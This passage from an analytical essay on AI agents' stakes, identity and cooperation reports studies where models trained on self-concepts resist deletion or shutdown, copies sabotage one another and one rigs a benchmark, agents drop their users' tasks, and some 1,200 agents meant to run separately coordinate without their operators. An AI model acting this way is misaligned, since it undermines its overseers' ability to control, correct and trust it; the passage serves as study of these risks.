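2. A language model learned by predicting text, and it had nothing to gain or lose from the events in that text.
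3. So language-model agents can imitate cooperation but can't really cooperate.

On this view, a language model trained on many accounts of divorce may be able to describe exactly how couples fight over a house, but it has never had anything of its own at stake.

The objection still allows for quite a lot of social life among agents. Downes and colleagues accept that conventions, the spread of opinions and changes in language don't require participants with interests. Agents without interests could therefore settle on a format for shared files and keep to it for years, which could be enough for a social structure. But by this argument they could not bargain, act collectively, punish one another or form new norms and institutions.

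To test whether consequences matter, Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Agents in groups of four took up to 36 units each from a common stock in each of eight rounds. In some groups, the amounts they took had no lasting effect. In others, each agent began with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per round and dropped out if its reserve ran out. To survive all eight rounds, an agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per round ((8 × 20 − 50)/8).

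Afterwards, the agents stated how much they would take depending on how much others took. When others took little, Llama agents with a reserve planned to take 12.1 units less than those without one, which brought their planned amount close to what they needed to survive. Nova agents with a reserve planned to take 8.8 units less, and Claude agents showed no clear difference. No agent planned to take the maximum in every case, whereas about 30% of people are free riders in a related game.

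This doesn't show that the agents lacked stakes, because, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the program granted every request in full, so no agent could harm another and there was nothing to free-ride on. The bankruptcies are more informative, since between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out because they took too little, although taking more would have hurt nobody. They may have been following a familiar story about sharing scarce resources instead of the actual rules, or they may have planned badly.

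The argument also has a weak point, because its first premise seems to require only that some outcomes be better than others for an agent, and having a goal is enough for that. Downes and colleagues distinguish between facing lasting consequences, pursuing a goal and learning from results. They think training on text does not provide the last of these, but concede that a model whose weights never change could in principle pursue a goal.

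The second premise also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which results do change the model. Downes and colleagues reply that this training rewards the model for being a good assistant, and so gives it no interest in the catch when it plays a fisherman in a simulation. Their reply is a good reason to be careful with simulated villages, but it is weaker for an agent that buys a company's office supplies, because getting the supplies is its actual job as an assistant.

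### Which stakes models bring with them

Anagnou and Salge define an agent as having a stake in something if its behaviour changes when that thing is affected or threatened. This definition is broad, since a thermostat would seem to have a stake in the temperature of a room. But it suits their study of norms, because punishment can maintain a norm as long as the agent responds to it, whether or not the agent suffers.

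Their example of pricing algorithms shows that punishment needs little psychology. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market and learn from the profits. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. They settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with the same settings. Because these algorithms learned from results, they may also meet Downes and colleagues' criterion, but they had no evolved drives and were not trained on text about revenge.

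Anagnou and Salge object that in experiments with language models, the experimenters usually supply the stakes. Ashery and colleagues (2025), for example, told agents to maximise their points, and that they would gain 100 for choosing the same name as their partner and lose 50 for choosing a different one. If the agents then agree on a name, the experiment shows that they can play for points, but not what they would treat as important without those instructions. Experiments on people set payoffs too, but researchers already know a good deal about what people want outside the laboratory.

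Anagnou and Salge suspect that models acquire "emulated stakes" in training, which are learned tendencies to act as though something matters, whether or not it matters to the model. In work they cite, Bito and colleagues (2026) had models vote in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when they had social reasons to, such as a named ballot or colleagues they would keep working with. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told agents in a simulated world that they would die if their energy fell below zero. Several models often abandoned a task that required crossing a deadly area, and GPT-4o completed it 33% of the time.

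Downes and colleagues would expect that an agent that seems to worry about its colleagues' opinion might still be following a script. For Anagnou and Salge, that could be enough for a norm if the colleagues can actually respond. A useful test is whether harsher punishment changes what the agent does, because a model can easily apologise and carry on as before. They suggest comparing vague instructions with explicit payoffs to find out which stakes a model brings to a task. An experimenter could tell one purchasing agent to "get a good deal" and give another a score for every dollar saved. If the first is more generous to the supplier's agent, the generosity probably comes from its training.

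### A shared budget

Suppose a company gives two agents $100 a day for computing. One translates manuals and the other checks invoices. If the company tells them only to divide the money, neither has any use for its share. They might well split it evenly because people often do, but neither would lose anything if the split were $90 and $10.

Now suppose the company tells each agent to finish as many of its own jobs as it can, at $1 per job. If each has 40 jobs waiting, they still have no conflict, because $80 pays for all of them. If each has 80, every extra dollar for the translator leaves one more invoice unchecked. A conflict of interest therefore requires scarcity as well as goals. In a small experiment described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats told GPT-5.6 agents to live as long as possible on a limited supply of tokens with a common pool. The agents ended up in a tragedy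 of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource by pursuing their own gain.

The agents can also face a cooperation problem. Suppose they settle on $50 each, and either can spend $10 a day tidying files that both use. Each time one of them tidies, they each save $6. If each has 80 jobs waiting, the results are as follows.

| Who tidies | Translator's jobs | Checker's jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
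| Both | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| Only the translator | 46 | 56 | 102 |
| Only the checker | 56 | 46 | 102 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the agents have no goals, they have no reason, on these numbers, to tidy or to refuse. If each has its own goal, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each finishes four more jobs by not tidying, whatever the other does. If the company tells both to maximise the total number of jobs, the dilemma disappears, because each agent that tidies adds two jobs to the total.

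Agents with separate goals can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Tidying costs an agent $4 overall and gives the other $6, so the earlier condition for reciprocity requires the chance of another day together to exceed 4/6, or two thirds. An agent that remembers yesterday can punish one that didn't tidy by refusing to tidy today. The punishment works if the other agent plans ahead for its jobs, even if it feels nothing about losing them.

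### Acting for someone else

People often act for interests that aren't their own. A lawyer may bargain over the sale of a client's house, and a diplomat may negotiate a border far from his own home. Their disagreements with the other side are still real, and courts and embassies are still institutions. This is a reason to doubt the objection that the conflict belongs to whoever wants the jobs done and that the agents merely carry it out.

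The comparison is imperfect, because lawyers and diplomats also have personal stakes. A lawyer wants her fee and could lose her licence if she cheats, which is part of the reason other people trust her. An AI agent has no licence to lose, but others can fine its owner, refuse to trade with the agent or cut off its access to something it needs for its task. The owner can also change the agent's goal overnight, which could end a conflict along with any cooperation that depended on the old goal.

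## Whether copies of one model are one agent or a group

Whether copies of one model behave like one agent or like a group depends on what they share. They can share weights, memory, goals and a view of who they are, but sharing one of these doesn't guarantee sharing the others. For example, an owner can give a second copy of an agent the same goal as the first or the opposite one.

Suppose a travel company runs two instances of one model. They write alike, but if one serves a customer with a nut allergy, the other will not have that information unless they share a file. If the company tells both to fill as many seats as they can, they have little reason to conflict, but if one buys for customers and the other sells for hotels, they will disagree about prices. If the company wants to shut one down and let the other finish its work, the response of the one being shut down may depend on whether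 it regards the other as itself, a colleague or a stranger.

An operator can change an agent's model, persona, memories or goals separately. A persona is a character that a model adopts, such as a patient travel adviser named Sam. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that two agents can share a persona but build up different memories, and that an agent can keep its history when the operator replaces the underlying model. An agent's goals and beliefs about itself may be in the model's weights, its context or external storage. If the company keeps Sam's goals in a file, a new model that reads the file will inherit them, though it may act on them differently.

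Copying the whole context makes two instances identical, but they usually don't stay identical for long. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the copies' contexts can differ from the next word onwards. Once the contexts differ, each copy has its own state, which is enough to make them two decision-makers.

### Where one AI ends

Philosophers call the question of what counts as one AI mind the individuation problem. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates.

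| What counts as one mind | Two conversations with the same model involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One mind | It behaves very differently in different conversations, and doesn't change as they go on |
| The hardware running the model | One or two, depending on the computers | One conversation can move between computers, and one computer can handle many conversations |
| The instance | Two minds | A conversation can switch from one model to another halfway through |
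| The thread, meaning the whole conversation whichever models take part | Two minds | One mind may be spread over several models |

The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the instance is the strongest of the four. They also consider two candidates based on personas, one within a single instance and one that can span many instances of a model.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four. He argues that only a transcript and the same weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores numerical records of each word it has processed and uses them at later steps. When Llama 3 70B predicts a word after 100 earlier ones, these records provide 64,000 connections to earlier steps. But anyone with the transcript and the weights can recompute the records, so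 the number is weaker evidence for a lasting mind than it seems. An operator can also recreate an instance from just the transcript and the weights.

One can ask whether instances form a group without settling this dispute. Two departments of a company belong to one legal person but can still bargain over a budget. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal to count language models at different levels for different purposes, and for social life the useful level is the one at which memories and goals can differ.

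### What a model takes itself to be

Training can change what a language model uses "I" to refer to, whereas people can't easily choose whether to regard their bodies or their careers as themselves. Beckmann and Butlin note that *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues (2026), explores how models could conceive of their own identity and what follows for safety.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested five such conceptions by training versions of five models to identify with their weights, their running instance, their family of related models, their goal or their preferences. For each conception, they used 1,200 short dialogues that explained what "I" refers to and when it ends. They excluded wishes, intentions and value judgements, so the dialogues never told a model to protect itself.

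The models nevertheless became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed to delete the weights, end the running instance or change some other part of the system. Models that identified with their weights rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Those that identified with their running instance rejected ending it 52 points more often, but those that identified with their goal rejected replacing it only 8 points more often. Most became more willing to accept changes to other parts.

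Hao and Ho then told each model about an identical copy running elsewhere. They asked whether the copy was the model itself, and whether the maintainer could shut the model down and give its work to the copy or to an unrelated system.

| What the model identified with | Called the copy itself | Accepted the copy as a replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
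| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The original models almost never treated a copy as themselves, and if anything preferred an unrelated replacement. So sharing weights, memory and goals isn't enough to make a model treat its copy as itself, but a fairly small amount of training is.

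The replacement results may partly reflect simple consistency. A model that has learned that it ends only when its weights no longer exist can infer that a copy with those weights will keep it going. The answers about making more copies are harder to explain this way, because the training never suggested that more copies were better. The original models approved a pointless copy of themselves 15% of the time, while models that identified with something a copy could share did so 42% to 53% of the time. Some of the increase was general, since the trained models also became more willing to copy unrelated systems. All of these results are answers to multiple-choice questions, and no model could copy anything.

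### Playing against a copy

Copies might also cooperate because each can expect the other to make the same choice. Suppose two agents each decide once whether to do a favour that costs 1 and gives the other 3. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *s*, an agent that helps can expect 3*s* − 1, and one that refuses can expect 3(1 − *s*). Helping looks better if

3*s* − 1 > 3(1 − *s*),

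which means that *s* must exceed two thirds. Two copies in the same position may well agree more often than that. But the argument is controversial, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Whatever the other does, refusing still earns one point more.

Programs that can read each other's code have a firmer basis for cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates in a one-off prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but either would defect against an equivalent program written in a different programming language. FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

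Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate. They need to be able to reason reliably about each other's code, but they don't need to be copies.

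Nobody can yet prove much from a language model's weights about what it will do, so its instances have to rely on what they know or hear about one another. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how a model plays when told that it is playing against itself. Two players each received 10 points in each of 20 rounds and could put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed point returned only 0.8 to its contributor. If both players gave everything, each would get 16 points a round, compared with 10 if neither gave anything.

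Long and Teplica had two different models play each other, but in some games they told each model that its opponent was itself. This changed contributions by as much as 4 points. Except for Llama 4, models told this tended to give less if their instructions put the common good first, and more if their instructions put their own score first. The effects were smaller when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name.

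They also ran games with four real copies. When the models knew they were playing copies, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if instructed to serve the common good, while Llama 4 contributed less if instructed to be selfish. These older models evidently didn't follow a general rule of trusting copies. They may have treated "you are playing yourself" as a hint about how clever or selfish the opponent was.

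### Identical agents, identical choices

Sharing weights has a clearer effect when nobody mentions it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

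The 18 agents were not acting as one mind, since a single agent would have created the branch once. They matched one another without knowing it, so they shared a habit rather than a convention. Such a habit is useful when copies need to make the same choice. Two copies that had to choose between Luigi's and Fabio's without talking, for example, would probably pick the same restaurant. But shared habits can also cause harm if the agents need to spread out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

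Similar agents are also poor at checking one another's work. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they always make the same mistakes, all five will miss it 20% of the time, so the extra four add nothing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

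Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

### Copies with incompatible tasks

Different goals can divide copies much more sharply than different memories. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. It ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each one for up to four hours.

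With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. They didn't guess that the others might be ordinary agents with different instructions. So having the same weights is not enough to make instances act as one agent.

The outcome of the conflicts depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, in which all three instances agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Being copies can't explain the difference, because three instances of Sonnet 4.6 are as alike as three of Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that successful models were better at considering what the other instances were trying to do, though some Mythos 5 episodes reached a truce only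 after one instance had won by force.

The truces didn't make the instances into one agent either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 instances agreed to time the program in each language and keep the fastest version. One instance looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The instances whose versions lost then gave up the tasks their users had set, which ended the conflict but might not have pleased the users.

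### When copies would make sacrifices

Copies have a relatedness of 1, but Hamilton's rule predicts generosity among them only if helping affects which copies someone makes.

Suppose a company runs ten instances of model A and ten of model B, and each would finish 10 jobs a day alone. Each instance of A gives up 1 job to help another instance of A finish 3 more, so every A finishes 12. If the company then runs more of whichever model finishes more jobs, A will spread, and so will its helping. If each A helps a B instead, the As finish 9 jobs each and the Bs 13, so the helpers will become rarer. If the company buys the cheaper model whatever its output, helping doesn't affect the number of copies. The instances of A have a relatedness of 1 to one another in all three cases.

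Training is the closest thing copies of a model have to reproduction, because it changes the weights that all later copies will have. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses each run's score to strengthen or weaken what the model did in that run. When one instance lowers its own score to raise another's, training strengthens whatever the recipient did and weakens the tendency to help. Training on individual scores can therefore discourage sacrifice even when every instance has identical weights.

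A shared score reverses this. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, which makes the comparison with kin selection, gives the example of five agents that each receive the team's total number of correct answers as their score. If one agent gives up a 20% chance of solving its own problem to help the others, the team loses 0.2 correct answers on average. The team gains more than that if the help raises each of the other four agents' chances by more than 5 percentage points. Training would then strengthen the sacrifice, and the model might go on making sacrifices later when the agents no longer share a score.

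Developers can also mix the two kinds of score. OpenAI did so with OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, using a setting called "team spirit". If *t* is the weight on the team's average score and 1 − *t* the weight on a player's own score, a favour that costs *c* and gives *b* to one of *n* − 1 teammates changes the helper's reward by

*t*(*b* − *c*)/*n* − (1 − *t*)*c*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and five players, this is positive only if *t* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The formula doesn't include how alike the players are.

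### Shulman's superorganisms

Selection could also happen in a market. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that it would favour groups of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the whole. He had in mind emulations, which are hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do human work. His argument goes roughly like this:

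1. Operators can save an emulation's state, copy it and delete it cheaply.
2. Emulations that accept deletion can get more work out of the same computers than emulations that resist it.
3. Competition among copies pushes wages down to the cost of running them, so even a modestly more productive group can outbid the others for computing power.
4. Without regulation, groups whose members accept deletion will therefore come to dominate.

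The argument depends mostly on the second premise. People work best when they are rested and interested, so an operator could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on such jobs. Operators could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep those that learned best and delete the rest. They could test a saved copy's loyalty thoroughly, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values.

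An emulation of a human might well object to this. Shulman suggested that some people would accept it because they care more about psychological similarity than one particular body or run. For them, losing a copy made last night might be like forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, knowing other copies would carry on their commitments.

He imagined a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Attackers who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could treat the losses as temporary because it could replace the dead with new copies. Ants that die outside the nest make a similar sacrifice, but their colony can't restore them from saved copies.

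The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping copies' values the same has drawbacks. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. Suppose specialists in billing and repairs each handle 90 of 100 jobs correctly in their own field, while one all-round version handles 70 in either. A group that keeps resetting every copy to the all-round version gets 20 fewer jobs right in every 100. If it lets copies specialise instead, their values may drift apart along with their skills.

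Hanson also doubted that shared values help agents coordinate as much as Shulman supposed. Agents can want the same thing and still get in one another's way, as the 18 identically named branches showed. Property, contracts and trade already coordinate people with different values. An emulation could similarly agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. Hanson pointed out that successful systems share values strongly within small units, such as a brain or a firm, and much less within species or nations. He accepted that identically trained workers would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but saw no reason for the resulting groups to grow without limit.

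AI agents already satisfy Shulman's first premise and weaken his second. Operators routinely end an instance after one task and start another from the same weights, and they don't need its consent. If agents don't resist, a group that welcomes deletion has no advantage over one that is indifferent to it. But Hanson's objection about learning still applies, because resetting an agent prevents its values from drifting but also discards what it has learned. Liu's chains of players showed how much a short note can leave out. Whether copies could avoid the problem by merging into a single mind is a separate question.

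### Disputed motives in the July 2026 incident

Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to run separately found one another. They soon had coordinators and assigned tasks, and some agents risked their own tasks to help the others.

The agents may have helped because they expected favours in return. This fits Anderson's observation that they seem mainly to have looked for others after getting stuck. It fits less well with the fact that some agents kept helping after they had finished their own tasks, since an agent that has finished its only task has little use for a returned favour. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* reports this detail from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that investigated the incident.

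The agents may also have sacrificed less than it seems. In an AI-assisted essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao notes that recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that its task was already lost. Like a sterile worker ant, such an agent has little left to lose, so even a weak inclination to help could be enough for it to make the sacrifice.

Another possibility is that the agents identified with the group. They called themselves a "swarm", though *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) suggests that such agents may be forming tribes instead. A tribe treats insiders and outsiders differently, which fits the observation in *Liquid intelligence* that the agents cooperated with one another but not with the people running the company. This selective cooperation also counts against general kindness as the motive.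 Hao and Ho's experiments make it plausible that a model's idea of itself affects its choices, but they didn't test the effect of belonging to a swarm. The agents may also have started calling themselves a swarm only after they began working together.

*Liquid intelligence* suggests that the agents had only a weak sense of where one ended and another began. Training rewards a model for producing text that leads to success, no matter who wrote the earlier part. So an agent that reads another's message may continue it as part of its own work.

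Training to collaborate is the best-supported explanation, because it comes partly from OpenAI. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was important in making them defer to others. It is less clear what the training taught them. If it rewarded shared success, agents should sacrifice more when they expect the group to gain more. A commenter on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that the agents may instead have learned to follow instructions they came across, much as ants follow trails. If so, sacrifice should depend on how forcefully others urged it. The commenter found examples of both patterns.

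*Liquid intelligence* offers some evidence against a training effect. It reports that in a public goods game, OpenAI's newer Sol model cooperated with copies of itself only slightly differently from how an older, smaller model did. But a brief game for points is a poor substitute for long work on a hard task, so this result doesn't outweigh OpenAI's account.

Much of the evidence for the agents' particular motives comes from what they wrote while reasoning. Newport objects in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that models sometimes write a plausible explanation unrelated to how they reached an answer. Models are also trained on many stories about rebellious machines, so an agent might write about sacrifice because the scene resembles such a story. Axios reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly accused a popular retelling of the incident of confusing a program with a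 person. A further problem is that METR relied on AI agents to analyse the enormous record. Rao reports METR's warning that these agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying.

Newport's objection is a good reason not to assume that an agent's explanation reveals its motives, but the words may still have affected what happened. Once an agent has written "the group needs this", that sentence is in its context and may soon be in another agent's too. Rao proposes changing what an agent writes while keeping everything else the same, to see whether its actions change. Researchers could test the motives in the same way, by replacing "swarm" with "other users" in the messages or making it impossible to return a favour, and then counting how many agents still gave up their own tasks.

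## Whether one large mind would replace a society of agents

Agents that need one another's knowledge or tools can trade, or they can combine into a single agent. People can't combine, but companies can by merging. Economists have a theory of when merging is worthwhile, and much of the debate about whether AI agents would combine starts from it.

### Why companies stop growing

In a market, prices coordinate people who have no common boss, while inside a company a manager decides who does what. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why anyone would set up a company if prices already coordinate people. He answered that using the market has costs. A purchase can involve finding a seller, bargaining, drawing up a contract, and checking that the seller keeps to it, according to notes on Coase from San José State University. A café employs a baker partly to avoid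 repeating these steps every morning.

Coase also explained why one giant company doesn't make everything. Managing has costs too, and each extra task tends to be harder to manage than the last. A company therefore grows until managing one more task costs as much as buying it from someone else. Suppose buying any task on the market adds $20 in searching, bargaining and checking, and managing the *n*th task inside the company costs *n* × 10 cents. The company will stop at 200 tasks. If AI cuts the cost of managing to *n* × 1 cent, the company will grow to 2,000 tasks. But if AI also cuts the cost of using the market to $2, the company will stop at 200 again. So AI will make companies larger only if it lowers the cost of managing by a larger proportion than the cost of trading.

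Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expects one large mind to replace a society of agents. He explains why in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Large companies are hard to manage partly because the people in them want different things. Some employees shirk, some managers care more about the size of their department than about profit, and other people have to watch them. If every worker were a copy of one AGI that wanted what the head of the company wanted, nearly all of these problems would disappear.

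The same reasoning applies between companies. Suppose a mine can dig ore for $50 a tonne and charges $80, but the ore is worth only $70 a tonne to a steelmaker. They don't trade, although a sale would create $20 of value. The mine could offer a discount to buyers who value the ore at less than $80, but then every buyer would claim to do so. If copies of one AGI ran both businesses, the steelmaking copy would have no reason to lie about what the ore was worth to it. Dai concludes that it might be most efficient for copies of one AGI to control everything, and that some countries might nationalise their economies to achieve this.

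### Merging two goals

Copies may start with the same goal, but Dai thinks that AIs with different goals could combine too. He had proposed in *trade or merge?* (2008) that two AIs could build a third, give it a weighted average of their goals, and hand over everything they own and know. His proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. If the two functions are *U*₁ and *U*₂, the new AI maximises

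*U* = *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two agree on beforehand.

Suppose one AI runs a dam and wants to generate electricity, and another runs the farms downstream and wants to grow crops. They can use the river in three ways.

| Plan | Dam's score | Farms' score | Merged score, *w* = 0.5 | Merged score, *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold water back for the evening peak | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |
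| Release water whenever crops need it | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Build a small second reservoir | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

With equal weights, the merged AI builds the reservoir, which is good for both. It does the same for any *w* between 2/7 and 5/7. Above 5/7, it holds the water back and the farms get 2. If the farms' AI could get 4 by refusing to merge, it would reject a weight that high. The two AIs therefore still have to bargain, but only once, at the start.

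The AIs also have to agree on how to compare their scores, because utilities have no common unit. If the dam's AI tripled all its numbers, its preferences would stay the same, but a merged AI that weighted both sets of scores equally would now hold the water back, which would score 16 against 15.5 for the reservoir. So each AI has a reason to exaggerate its scores unless the other can inspect its goals.

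Dai argues that merging reduces the need for enforcement. Trading partners have to keep checking on each other, and companies that merge have to keep checking on their managers. Two AIs that merged would need to check only once, when they built the new AI, that it had the agreed goal. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might therefore choose to merge into a single AI. AIs that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. This process could stop once two large groups remained, since nobody would be left to act as the third party.

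In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai adds that merged AIs wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That seems right for rules that restrain conflicting interests, but agents with a shared goal still need conventions. The two people choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's want the same thing and can still end up in different restaurants.

A more basic objection is that today's AIs have nothing so easy to average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) argues that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them, AIs could merge goals no more easily than humans could. It also compares AIs reading one another's code to people coordinating by looking at one another's brain scans. AIs with a separate, readable goal might have an advantage because they could merge, but developers don't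 yet know how to build a general AI that way. Future AIs might still merge, and language models give little evidence either way.

### Companies run by copies

Copying is much closer to what AI companies already do. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central version, "mega-Sundar", would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. Patel gives only a 25% chance that this roughly describes how fully automated firms will work.

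The weakest part of the picture is the idea that one mind could absorb what its many copies learn, which Hanson also doubted in the case of Shulman's superorganisms. Patel expects AIs to absorb these lessons through summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to their weights. Agents already use summaries, and those in Liu's games lost a lot by relying on them. The other methods would have to work across millions of copies without one copy's lessons damaging another's.

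Patel doesn't think that a company run by copies of one mind would inevitably take over the economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that planning inside a company needs an outside test, which profits and losses provide. If the head of a restaurant chain wrongly believes that customers want smaller portions, and copies of the head run every branch, none of them is likely to object. A rival chain that serves larger portions would soon reveal the mistake by taking the customers, but if there were only one chain, people might go on eating there for years. Patel also expects the conflicts of interest that copying removes within the company to reappear between the company and its shareholders, who would know as little as they do now while the copies knew everything.

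### Joining minds

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider a closer union, in which two minds connect so fully that each can use whatever the other knows. They write mainly about human brains, whose two halves are joined by 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. On their account, cutting these fibres leaves two minds with separate knowledge and attention, and connecting two people's brains on a similar scale might join two minds into one. Implants of the time had far fewer connections, and the one they cite for controlling a robotic hand had 96 electrodes. They expect minds that already run as software to be more straightforward to connect, as a problem in computer science.

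A joined mind could notice things that two people in conversation would miss. An economist and a physicist might each know half of a useful analogy, but neither would know to ask the other about it. Joining could also stop free-riding, because members of a group could make sure that their aims matched the group's.

Sotala and Valpola also describe many ways joining could fail. Two minds that support communism might join, study it further, and find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. A mind that holds other people's secrets can't join another without betraying their trust. An enemy might build a flawed mind for a group to absorb.

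Minds could also merge only partly. Sotala and Valpola imagine an extreme case in which several groups share almost all their memories and differ only in their goals. Such groups would have little to teach one another, but they could still bargain and fight, so they would have as much reason as ever to make treaties.

### Knowledge that stays local

The best-known argument against putting one mind in charge of everything comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that a central planner can't run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is hard to put into words, or goes out of date before it reaches the centre. A shopkeeper may know which customer always wants peppermint ice cream, and a haulier may know which lorry is coming back half empty. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions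 that depend on it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether powerful AI overturns this argument. Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as the managers of cafés in a chain. Managers put more effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes if they own the café, because they keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with headquarters. If managers can't pass that knowledge on, the model always favours local ownership, which matches Hayek's conclusion.

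If the knowledge can travel, the result depends on three more quantities. Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could still get without headquarters. And let *K* be the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of at once. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

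λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés, with λ = 2 and α = 0.3. If headquarters can follow only five of them, the right-hand side is 2.73, so the condition fails and either arrangement could be better. If it can follow seven, the right-hand side falls to 1.95, and central ownership is better. AI can reduce both of Hayek's obstacles by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can use and by letting headquarters process more of that data.

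Some companies moved in this direction long before language models. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This rise fits the model, but it could have other causes, and a market where four companies make 40% of sales is still far less concentrated than a monopoly.

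Easy copying can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. If a chain's expertise fits in a file, each café could have its own copy and need headquarters less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, though they expect the centre to keep its advantage where the cafés' decisions depend heavily on one another. They also note that machines create more situations that nobody can plan for. A central AI would have to predict an economy full of other AIs, and those AIs might change as quickly as its ability to predict them improves.

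One reply to Dai, much like Hanson's to Shulman, is that agents with shared goals would still face other coordination problems. In a large company, for example, the overall plan may be too complicated for any worker to follow. Copies of one AGI wouldn't lie to one another, but each would still have to work out which of the many things it had learned the other copies needed to know. The company could reduce this problem by running each division almost as a separate business, with only occasional intervention from the centre. That might preserve most of the efficiency Dai hopes for, but the company would then contain many decision-makers with lasting roles.

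### Different owners

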